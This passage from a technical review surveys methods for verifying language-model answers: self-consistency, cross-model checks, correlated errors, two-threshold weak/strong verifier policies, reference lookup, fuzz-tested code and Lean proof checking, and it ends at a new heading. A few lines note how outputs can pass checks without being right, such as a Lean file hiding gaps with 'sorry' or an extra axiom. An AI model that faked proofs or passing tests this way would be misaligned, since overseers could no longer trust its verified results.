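where λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2, so checking 8 solutions 32 times each costs 8 × 65 = 520 units, while a vote among the same 8 solutions costs 8.

With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, the verifier matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed eight times as much computation once the verifications were counted. Beating the best self-consistency result by 3.8% took 128 times as much. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%. The verifier was a fine-tuned copy of the answering model, so a model with different knowledge might do better.

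A second model can also answer the question itself instead of examining an argument. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured agreement among ten samples from the answering model, then agreement between those and ten samples from another model. They trained a neural network to estimate the best that any method could do with the first ten samples alone, and found that existing self-consistency scores were close to that limit. Adding the comparison with samples from Llama-3-70B raised AUROC by a further 0.07 to 0.10 on three sets of factual questions.

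To save computation, Xue and colleagues consulted the other model only when agreement among the first ten samples was neither high nor low. Consulting Llama-3-70B on 40 to 49% of questions gave 70% of the full gain. Getting 95% of the gain required consulting it on 72 to 87% of questions, so the saving was fairly modest.

The relative size of the models affects the added computation more. That computation is roughly the share of questions passed on, multiplied by the verifier's size and divided by the answering model's size. A 70-billion-parameter verifier consulted on 40% of a 7-billion-parameter model's questions adds four times the original computation. A 13-billion-parameter model checking a 70-billion-parameter one adds at most 19%, and Xue and colleagues found that such weaker verifiers also helped.

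Combining two kinds of agreement can rank answers better overall but add few right answers at the coverage an operator wants. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combining both kinds on a set of ambiguous questions lowered the AURC (lower is better) to 0.278, from 0.325 for the better of the two alone. When the system answered 80% of the questions, its accuracy on those rose only from 59.5% to 60.2%.

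### Earlier methods in which models probe each other

In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested two ways for several models to decide together whether to abstain from answering. In the cooperative method, other models comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model reads the comments and accepts or rejects it. A variant in which one model plays all the reviewers takes eight model calls. In the competitive method, other models propose three alternative answers and write a passage supporting each. The original model answers again after reading each passage, and the system abstains if the answer changes in most cases.

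Feng and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama2-70B and ChatGPT on four tasks. One of their methods had the highest selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer) in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but often left many questions unanswered. On the MMLU exam questions, ChatGPT's selective accuracy was 94.7% with their competitive method and 76.6% with a self-consistency threshold. Judging by the published scores, ChatGPT answered only 34% of the questions with the competitive method, compared with 80% with self-consistency.

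Out of every 100 questions, the competitive method withheld about 38 right answers to avoid 28 wrong ones, while self-consistency withheld about 7 right and 13 wrong. The competitive method could suit an application where errors are very harmful, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the two methods answered such different shares of the questions. A model may also change its answer after reading a persuasive false passage because it is easily persuaded, rather than because it didn't know the answer.

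### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often different models share errors. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

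Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. When either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement on errors was about 5 points higher. So although a more capable verifier knows more, it is also more likely to share the answering model's remaining errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct.

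Taking a majority vote among models doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. By comparison, if 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

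Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the errors that survive even a unanimous vote. Suppose each of M models has probability p of answering a question correctly, and a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer with probability s. On that question, the chance that all of them agree on the tempting answer is

[(1 − p)s]^M

With four models and p = 0.3, this is about 10% if s is 0.8 but 0.2% if s is 0.3. Liu averages this over questions of varying difficulty. In tests with four models from different companies, all four gave the same wrong answer on 0 of 60 competition mathematics problems, 3% of GPQA Diamond questions and 14.3% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The GPQA Diamond figures may be unreliable, because the panel's most common answer was right on only 36.9% of the questions, while one of its members, Sonnet 4.6, got more than 75% right in the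 deliberation experiments. Something in the setup probably lowered the scores.

Some pairs of models make more independent errors than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much better a program compressed their texts together than separately, after correcting for which characters each model used. They also measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always.

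The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the most different pairs shared errors more often than chance. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. An operator could compute the compression measure from ordinary responses, without labelled answers. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing verifiers this way catches more errors.

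## A cheap verifier backed by an expensive one

A cheap verifier that makes some of the same mistakes as the answering model can still save work if a more reliable, expensive check backs it up. The system accepts the cheap check's result in clear cases and runs the expensive check only when that result is uncertain. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out how best to divide cases between the two checks, and built a procedure called Selective Strong Verification that learns the division while it runs.

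The weak verifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts the answer, rejects it, or calls the strong verifier and follows its verdict. The strong verifier could be a person or a test in the real world, and Kiyani and colleagues treat its verdict as the truth. They measure the false-accept rate among wrong answers, the false-reject rate among right ones, and how often the system calls the strong verifier. Calling the strong verifier for every answer brings both error rates to zero but takes the most resources.

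### Why the best policy has two thresholds

Suppose the weak verifier is calibrated, so that its score is the probability that an answer is right. If the loss from one strong check is set to 1, accepting a wrong answer has a loss of *a*, and rejecting a right one has a loss of *b*. Rejecting a wrong answer has no loss, whereas Chow's rule assigns a loss to every abstention.

An answer with score W is wrong with probability 1 − W, so accepting it costs a(1 − W) on average. Rejecting it costs bW on average. The best policy takes the cheapest of the three options at each score, which gives an expected cost of

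E[min(1, a(1 − W), bW)]

where E stands for the average over all answers.

As the score rises, the cost of rejecting increases linearly from zero, the cost of accepting decreases linearly to zero, and the cost of a strong check stays at 1. Rejecting costs less than a strong check only when the score is below 1/b, and accepting costs less only when it is above 1 − 1/a. The strong check can therefore have the lowest cost only between those two scores. No rule based on the same score has a lower expected cost than choosing the action with the lowest cost at each score.

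With a = 10 and b = 4, the system accepts above 0.9, rejects below 0.25 and pays for a strong check in between.

| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of a strong check | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.4 | 3.84 | 1 | accept |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | strong check |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | reject |

The middle range disappears when mistakes do little harm. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, rejecting beats a strong check at scores below 0.67 and accepting beats it at scores above 0.5, so the check is never the best choice. The system then needs only one threshold, at a/(a + b), which is 0.57 here. More generally, a strong check is never worthwhile if 1/a + 1/b is greater than 1, whichever weak verifier the operator uses.

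### Calibrated scores can still be useless

A weak verifier that gives every answer the same score is calibrated if that score equals the share of right answers, but the score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The invented verifiers below are all calibrated, and each scores 100 answers, 68 of them right. The costs are again a = 10 and b = 4.

| Scores | Strong checks | Total cost |
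|---|---|---|
| 0.68 for all 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.80 for 70, 0.40 for 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.96 for 50, 0.60 for 30, 0.10 for 20 | 30 | 58 |
| 0.95 for 70, 0.05 for 30 | 0 | 41 |

The second verifier's scores are informative, since the answers it scores 0.80 are right twice as often as those it scores 0.40. But it saves nothing, because both scores fall between the thresholds. It lacks what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, which is how often the scores come close to 0 or 1. The formula leaves out the cost of running the weak verifier. With that cost included, a system using either of the first two verifiers would cost more than one that sent every answer straight to the strong check.

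### Moving the thresholds during use

The two-threshold theorem assumes calibrated scores and a fixed mix of questions. Selective Strong Verification doesn't need either assumption. It keeps adjusting its thresholds, rather than setting them once on labelled data, to hold the false-accept rate near a limit α and the false-reject rate near a limit β.

Only wrong answers can cause false accepts, so the accept threshold τ moves only when the strong verifier finds a wrong answer. Its new value is

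τ + η(x − α)/q

where η is the step size and x is 1 if the answer scored above the threshold and 0 if it didn't. The probability that the system would send that answer for a strong check is q. After each right answer that the strong verifier sees, the reject threshold moves by a matching rule, and a further rule keeps the two thresholds from crossing.

With a step size of 0.01 and a false-accept limit of 15%, the accept threshold falls by 0.0015 each time the strong verifier finds a wrong answer in the uncertain range, where the system checks everything. If the system checks a random one in ten answers above the threshold, each wrong answer it finds there raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.85/0.1, or 0.085. When 15 of every 100 wrong answers score above the threshold, the random checks catch 1.5 of them on average and raise the threshold by about 0.13, while the other 85 lower it by the same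 total amount. The threshold then stays the same on average, with the false-accept rate at or slightly below its limit.

Without the random checks, the system would get no feedback on the answers it accepts, so a threshold that was too low could stay there and let wrong answers through indefinitely. If 70 of every 100 answers fall outside the uncertain range, checking a tenth of them adds only seven strong checks.

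Another way to avoid premature trust is to assume the model is unreliable until evidence shows otherwise. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups answers by the model's confidence and sends them to a human expert until a lower bound on the accuracy at that confidence level is high enough. In a run of 50,000 questions, even a level at which the model is always right needs 126 expert verdicts before the bound passes 0.9. The method also penalizes long queues for the expert, so it accepts more doubtful answers when the expert has a backlog. But it assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays fixed. Once the bound is high enough, the method stops gathering evidence at that level, so it could miss a later decline that random checks would catch.

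In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) also studied missing feedback, moving systems from one dataset to another on which the model was wrong more often than the error target allowed. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 moves, and so did thresholds updated online, at all seven step sizes tested. A monitor with full feedback on every answer approved none of the 16 moves. The online result is weak evidence because the published update rule lowers the threshold after an error, which would release more answers. Either the formula has a misprint or the method adjusted the threshold in the wrong direction.

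### What the strong checks bought on puzzles and mathematics

Kiyani and colleagues tested their procedure on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each proposal, and a program that had the solution served as the strong verifier. One wrong digit usually makes the puzzle unsolvable. The table shows results for several error limits, each applied to both kinds of error.

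| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong calls per puzzle | Weak calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier only | 44.2% | 5.32 | 0 |
| Limit of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 5.19 |
| Limit of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 5.22 |
| Limit of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 5.18 |
| Limit of 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 | 5.04 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 | 6.00 |

With a 1% limit, the system solved nearly as many puzzles as with strong checks on every digit, using 46% fewer strong calls. The first two or so strong calls per puzzle raised the share solved by 8.5 percentage points, and the next 3.26 added only 2.1. Even with every digit checked, the model solved fewer than half of the puzzles, because it still had to find the right digit itself after a check stopped a wrong one.

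Kiyani and colleagues count calls but not what they cost. At the 1% limit, the system makes 5.19 weak calls to avoid 2.45 strong ones, so it saves money only if a weak call costs less than about 47% of a strong one. In this experiment, the strong verifier was a short program and the weak one was a large language model, so checking every digit with the program would have been cheaper. Avoiding strong calls saves money when the strong verifier is a person or something else that costs far more than a model call.

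On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions one at a time until the system accepted one or ran out of attempts. DeepSeek-Chat scored the solutions, and GPT-4o, which had the answer key, was the strong verifier. On the hardest level, the system solved 60% of the problems with an average of 2 GPT-4o calls per problem. When GPT-4o checked every solution, the system solved 63.5% with 2.8 calls. Using 29% fewer calls therefore lowered the share of problems solved by 3.5 percentage points, a much worse tradeoff than on Sudoku.

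The weak scores explain much of the difference between easy and hard problems.

| MATH level | Answers right | AUROC of the weak score | Mean distance of the score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 0.88 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 82.7% | 0.84 | 0.448 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 0.74 | 0.358 |

On level 2, half of the scores were above 0.996 or below 0.004. On level 5, half were between 0.158 and 0.842, and the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped much more. On hard problems, more answers therefore fall between the thresholds, and the weak verifier's decisions on the rest are less reliable. The answering model also makes more errors on these problems, so there are more wrong answers that the weak verifier could accept.

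Decisive scores aren't necessarily good probabilities. On level 2, the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 0.089. Scoring every answer 0.922 would have lowered it to 0.072. Much of the savings on easy problems probably comes from the answering model being right so often.

### When the second check can also be wrong

In many systems, the second step uses more compute but is only another attempt by a model. Extra checking can then lower accuracy, which can't happen when the strong verifier is always right. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, had Qwen3-4B solve problems and trained a small classifier to decide when the same model should check and repair its solution. On 500 MATH problems, checking every solution gave 75.5% accuracy, and checking the 48% that the classifier picked gave 76.3%, a difference that could be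 due to chance. Selective checking clearly made fewer right answers wrong, on 1.0% of problems instead of 2.2%. On a set of commonsense questions, checking everything lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

In the same study, doubling the token limit on the first attempt, without any check, matched the accuracy of selective checking with fewer tokens. It gave 76.0% accuracy for 5,124 tokens, while selective checking used an average of 7,104 tokens per problem, including the first attempt. Many of the failures that the check repaired were solutions that had hit the original token limit. Dip and colleagues therefore advise operators to tune the length of the first attempt before adding a check.

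A small model's score can also determine when a coding agent should consider alternatives. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scores each step the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. The agent MiniMax-M2.7 compared alternatives on 3.4% of steps and fixed 77.2% of 500 software problems, up from 75.5% without the comparisons, at 1.09 times the cost. Comparing alternatives at every step with an untrained version of the small model gave 76.4% at 2.26 times the cost. Zou and colleagues assume that running the small model is free, which understates both costs, and the 1.7-point gain is about the size of the variation between runs. Still, these results give no sign that comparing alternatives at every step would have been better.

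### Learning which weak verifier to use

Selective Strong Verification relies on a single weak verifier, which may suit some questions better than others. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends it to a pool of weak verifiers. Its procedure, OMVV, learns which of them to call as questions arrive. OMVV gives each verifier its own pair of thresholds and adjusts them in nearly the same way as Selective Strong Verification does.

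OMVV picks a verifier at random, with probabilities proportional to weights that start out equal. For a verifier with score s and price c, the loss is

λ(s − g)² + (1 − λ)c

where g is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ sets how much accuracy counts against price. After each round, OMVV multiplies every verifier's weight by a factor that shrinks as its estimated loss grows. The accuracy part is known only for the verifier it called, and only if it also called the strong one. OMVV therefore divides that part by the probability of seeing it, so that rarely called verifiers get a fair estimate over time.

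Suppose two verifiers have prices of 0.1 and 0.2, λ is 0.5, and OMVV has an equal chance of calling either. It calls the cheaper one, which gives a wrong answer a score of 0.9. If a strong check was certain to happen, the accuracy part of the loss is 0.5 × 0.9², divided by the one-half chance of calling that verifier, or 0.81. Adding 0.05 for the price gives an estimated loss of 0.86. The other verifier's estimated loss is 0.10, all from its price. With a learning rate of 0.1, the chance of calling the cheaper verifier next time drops from 50% to about 48%. Over many updates, calls shift toward the verifier with the lower loss.

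OMVV also uses agreement between answers as a second signal, a form of self-consistency. GPT-4o-mini writes five answers to each question, and OMVV combines the verifier's score for an answer with the share of the other four that agree with it. This second signal matters because the two weak verifiers, Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, gave even wrong MATH answers an average score of 0.83 to 0.84.

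The table compares OMVV with Selective Strong Verification run separately with each weak verifier, with both error limits at 20%. The tasks are MATH, logic-grid puzzles (Zebra Logic), trivia questions, and pairs of linear equations from DeepMind Mathematics. Cost is the average per answer reviewed, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 for the weak verifiers and 1 for the strong one.

| Task | Method | Problems solved | False accepts | False rejects | Answers sent to the strong verifier | Cost |
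|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen 1.5B | 67.75% | 76.6% | 8.5% | 27.1% | 0.3713 |
| MATH | Qwen 3B | 69.75% | 58.5% | 8.1% | 14.3% | 0.3425 |
| MATH | OMVV | 73.25% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 0.3080 |
| Zebra Logic | Qwen 1.5B | 75.00% | 55.6% | 16.2% | 27.2% | 0.3718 |
| Zebra Logic | Qwen 3B | 72.50% | 83.6% | 2.2% | 19.6% | 0.3962 |
| Zebra Logic | OMVV | 85.50% | 18.4% | 19.8% | 24.6% | 0.3659 |
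| TriviaQA | Qwen 1.5B | 80.25% | 40.3% | 4.1% | 19.3% | 0.2932 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 3B | 80.50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 14.5% | 0.3447 |
| TriviaQA | OMVV | 83.25% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 0.2778 |
| Linear equations | Qwen 1.5B | 92.67% | 48.1% | 46.4% | 17.2% | 0.2717 |
| Linear equations | Qwen 3B | 93.83% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 17.0% | 0.3700 |
| Linear equations | OMVV | 96.67% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 14.9% | 0.2627 |

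OMVV solved the most problems at the lowest cost on all four tasks, and it was the only method to stay within both error limits. Its lead over the larger verifier on MATH is 14 problems out of 400, which could be partly luck, but its lead on Zebra Logic is much wider. It is unclear how much of OMVV's advantage comes from choosing between verifiers, because the comparison doesn't separate that choice from the agreement signal. A fairer baseline would give each single verifier the agreement signal too.

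The cost advantage depends on the prices, which Hajihashemi and Shen assigned. On MATH, OMVV calls the strong verifier more often than the 3-billion-parameter model does alone, so if a strong check cost 2 instead of 1, OMVV would cost 0.503 per answer and that model 0.485. The same change would reverse the order on Zebra Logic. On that task and the linear equations, the strong verifier is a program that compares the answer with a known solution, yet it has the same price as a call to GPT-4o. At the program's real cost, checking every answer with it would be the obvious choice. The loss used to choose a verifier leaves out the price of strong checks, which is the largest expense, so the guarantee that OMVV's loss approaches that of the best single verifier doesn't cover that price.

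The published figures for MATH are also inconsistent. Subtracting the cost of the strong checks from the total leaves 0.113 per answer for weak verifiers, which implies that OMVV called the cheaper weak verifier about 87% of the time. But Hajihashemi and Shen report that OMVV called it with an average probability of 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. At those rates, the weak verifiers would cost 0.145 to 0.181 per answer and the total would be 0.340 to 0.376, which would eliminate most or all of the saving over the larger verifier's 0.3425.

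On MATH and TriviaQA, GPT-4o's verdicts served as the ground truth, so any mistakes it made count as correct decisions. Such mistakes may be rare, because GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, which is easier than judging it from scratch. A deployed system has no reference answers, and GPT-4o would be a much less reliable strong verifier without them.

### How firm the error limits are

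The single-verifier baselines broke the 20% limit on false accepts on every task, by up to 64 points, although Kiyani and colleagues prove that their procedure controls this rate. The proof allows for some slack. With probability 1 − δ, the false-accept rate is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(qN)) + ln(4/δ)/(3qN)

where N is the number of wrong answers seen so far and q is now the lowest probability of a strong check. The first term mainly covers the time the threshold needs to reach the right place. The other two cover the luck involved in checking only a sample of the confident cases. The table works this out for a step size of 0.05, random checks on one confident answer in ten, and δ = 0.05.

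| Wrong answers seen | Slack | Highest false-accept rate allowed with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 23% |

The MATH run had at most 2,000 answers (five for each of 400 problems), and many of them were right. With a few hundred wrong answers, even a false-accept rate of 76.6% could be consistent with the guarantee. The guarantee's exact slack is unknown because Hajihashemi and Shen don't give their step sizes or how often they checked at random.

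OMVV's own guarantee is even looser, because OMVV updates each verifier's thresholds only in the rounds when it calls that verifier. With the same settings and 400 wrong answers split evenly between two verifiers, the slack is about 1.0, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any result. OMVV stayed within its limits in these runs, but the theorem didn't ensure that it would.

Short runs can do much better than the bound. In Kiyani and colleagues' MATH runs with 5% limits, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%. However, the researchers used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different levels, and someone setting up a new deployment may not have the data to choose these well. The order of the questions also matters. The 3-billion-parameter verifier's false-accept rate on MATH was 58.5% in the main comparison but 20.0% in a run that switched between easy and hard problems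 every 100 questions.

Even after a long run, the limits hold only on average over all questions. Suppose a system checks 800 wrong answers about common topics and 200 about rare ones, and accepts 5% of the first group and 55% of the second. It has accepted 150 of 1,000, which meets a 15% limit, but users who ask about rare topics get little protection.

A limit on false accepts also doesn't determine the selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong, because that share also depends on the model's base accuracy. If a system's false accept and false reject rates are both exactly at a 15% limit, and it releases every right answer it doesn't falsely reject, about 1.5% of its released answers would be wrong at the base accuracy of MATH level 2 and about 16% at that of level 5.

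Kiyani and colleagues suggest letting the thresholds depend on the question as well as the score. That could protect the rare topics, but if each kind of question had its own pair of thresholds, there would be fewer wrong answers for setting each pair, and its guarantee would be looser.

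## Checks by database lookup, code execution and formal proof

In several of those experiments, the strong verifier was a program that already had the solution. A system answering a new question has no such solution, but it can sometimes look up a record, run the code it has written, or pass a proof to a proof checker. These checks rely on a record or a computation instead of a model's judgment, but they usually settle a narrower question than the user asked.

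### Looking up references

Language models sometimes invent references, and a bibliographic database can help expose them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on a mix of real references and references with one of 14 kinds of error, such as an invented title, swapped authors or the wrong conference. If a reference passes a full check, the paper exists and its details match. A separate, claim-level check is needed to establish whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

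The simplest lookup checks only whether a reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper, leads to a record. It caught 22% of the false references. More than half of the real references in the collection have no DOI, and a false reference can carry the DOI of another paper.

The table gives results for 1,119 references, 54% of them false. "From memory" means the model had no access to a database. Bibtex-updater, written by Kim and colleagues, is a rule-based program that compares a reference with database records.

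| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from memory | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, from memory | 89.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with up to five database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1, free to call bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% |
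| Bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Bibtex-updater, then GPT-5.1 if uncertain | 97.4% | 3.9% |

Most models took a median of 1 to 10 seconds per reference. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, took about 19 seconds and still flagged most of the real references.

### What the extra lookups bought

Giving GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference raised the share of false references it caught by 13 percentage points, but also made it flag more real ones. Kim and colleagues assume that about 2% of the references in conference submissions are false. At that rate, 1,000 references would include 20 false ones. GPT-5.1 would catch about 17 of them from memory and 19 with lookups, but the number of real references it flagged would rise from 403 to 468. A person has to check every flagged reference, which probably costs far more than the lookups. Access to bibtex-updater multiplied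 Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate by about 3.4.

The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, which is a poor rule because every database lacks some real papers. If three databases each independently lacked 10% of real papers, this rule would flag 27% of real references, while requiring all three to lack a match would flag only 0.1%. In practice, the databases' gaps overlap more, especially for new papers, so the difference between the two rules is smaller.

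The last row of the table shows the same program and model as the row for GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater, but run in a fixed order. Bibtex-updater checks every reference first, settles 86% of them, and passes only the remaining 14% to the model. This lowers the false-alarm rate from 47.0% to 3.9% with almost no loss in detection. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the list of error types. On a second set of references, the false-alarm rate was about 2 percentage points higher.

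A chatbot's own references may be false much more often than 2% of the time. In one set of 341 references that ChatGPT wrote, 169 were false. At that rate, about two thirds of the references flagged by GPT-5.1 with database lookups would be false, but the system would still withhold nearly half of the real ones.

A missing record is weaker evidence when the paper is recent, because databases lag behind publication. GPT-5.1, working from memory, also flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. An operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. If citing a real paper with the wrong details doesn't count, bibtex-updater alone does better than the two-stage system.

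### Running a program before releasing it

A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing a set of tests shows only that the program is correct on those inputs.

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to write a program that finds which zero in a list to change to a one to make the longest run of ones. If several positions tied, the program had to return the last. In the list 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, changing position 2 or position 12 (counting from zero) makes a run of four, and the program returned 2 instead of 12. As printed, the program is right whenever there is no tie, so it would pass any number of tests without ties.

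Jeong and colleagues generated tests by fuzzing to cover more cases. Fuzzing runs a program on random inputs and repeatedly alters them to reach more of its code. They ran each problem's reference solution, a program known to be correct, and recorded its outputs as the expected ones. This gave at least 600 tests per problem.

### Error control with generated tests

Calibration uses the generated tests instead of human labels. By default, a program counts as right if it would pass at least 65% of the tests the generator can produce, which is a lenient definition. The method can't run every possible test, so it runs some and computes a lower bound on the pass rate. It adds tests until the bound reaches 65% or it has run 150 tests.

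Seven passes in a row are enough to show a pass rate above 65%, because a program with a true pass rate of 65% would manage that only 4.9% of the time. A stricter definition would require 59 straight passes to show a pass rate of 95% and 299 to show 99%, and 299 is over the method's limit. The stated 5% chance of a wrong label also requires a fresh batch of tests for the final bound. If the method reused the tests it had used to decide when to stop, a program just below 65% would get another chance to qualify after every test.

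The method then uses the labels to set the threshold for releasing programs. With an error limit of 30%, it reserves 5 percentage points for programs that the tests wrongly label as right. It looks for the lowest threshold at which the upper bound on the labelled error rate is at most 25%, with a correction for trying several thresholds. The overall guarantee holds with 90% confidence.

The default version scores a new program by the average log-probability of its tokens. It uses tests only for calibration, so a program can be released without running any. A second version runs tests on each new program and averages the token score with the share of tests passed. The table shows both versions. Its last two rows use a slightly stricter definition of a correct program, with a pass rate of at least 70%.

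| Model and problems | Score | Error limit | Wrong without abstaining | Coverage | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, APPS | Token probability | 30% | 43.1% | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Token probability | 30% | 20.7% | 16.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o, Mercury | Token probability | 30% | 17.0% | 99.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | Token probability | 40% | 29.4% | 99.6% | 30.0% |
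| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MBPP | Token probability and tests | 25% | 49.1% | 57.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HumanEval | Token probability and tests | 25% | 30.5% | 77.8% | 11.2% |

On Mercury and on MBPP with GPT-4o, the model already met the error limit without abstaining, so the system released almost everything. GPT-4o also met the limit without abstaining on HumanEval, but the system released only 16% of its programs, probably because HumanEval has too few problems to show with the required confidence that the error rate is low enough.

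Running tests before release seems to preserve many more correct programs than filtering by the token score. GPT-4o solved about 57 of every 100 APPS problems, and filtering by the token score kept 26 of those solutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 51 of every 100 MBPP problems, and filtering by the score that included tests kept 49. The models and problems differ, but the gap is large.

Some of that advantage would disappear in practice. The tests in the release score and the tests used for grading came from the same reference solutions, so their agreement isn't surprising. A new task has no reference solution. Jeong and colleagues note that a language model or a person can write the tests instead, but the guarantee would then cover only agreement with those tests. If a model misreads the task and writes both the program and the tests, the program can pass them all and still do the wrong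 thing.

More tests don't always help either. On APPS, using 21 of the benchmark's own tests per problem gave 33.9% coverage, with 22.6% of released programs wrong. The larger set of fuzzed tests gave almost exactly the same results. Jeong and colleagues describe the smaller set as less efficient, but these figures don't support that.

Running tests takes processor time but no model calls. If a test took 10 milliseconds, 150 tests would take 1.5 seconds, but slow programs could take much longer. Code written by a model should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage other files. Writing the tests could easily cost more than running them, since someone has to prepare each problem for the fuzzing tool or pay for a model to write tests.

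### How a proof checker decides

A computation can sometimes settle a question completely. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), three researchers working with Claude found one with 668 rows in August 2026, the smallest size for which none had been known. Checking every pair of rows takes about 150 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. If the sum is zero for every pair, the answer is right, however the researchers found it.

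Most theorems have no such shortcut and need a proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel checks whether the proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. The kernel either accepts or rejects the proof, so there is no score threshold to calibrate.

A file that Lean accepts may not prove what it appears to prove. Its writer can use the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or declare an extra axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean's reference manual explains how to list everything a theorem relies on, which exposes both. The manual places unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that someone write the theorem in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the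 submitted proof in a sandbox and checks it again outside the sandbox, optionally with a second, independently developed checker as well. It also confirms that the proof establishes the trusted statement.

A bug could still affect every checker used. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could let an invalid proof through. A more common concern is that the formal statement may not match the question.

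Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed code, but no valid proof of it exists. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous for selective answering. If the statement covered only n = 3, Lean would accept a proof of it, and a system that checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would release it as an answer to the full question.

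Checking the statement can take a lot of expert time. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines. According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

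### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

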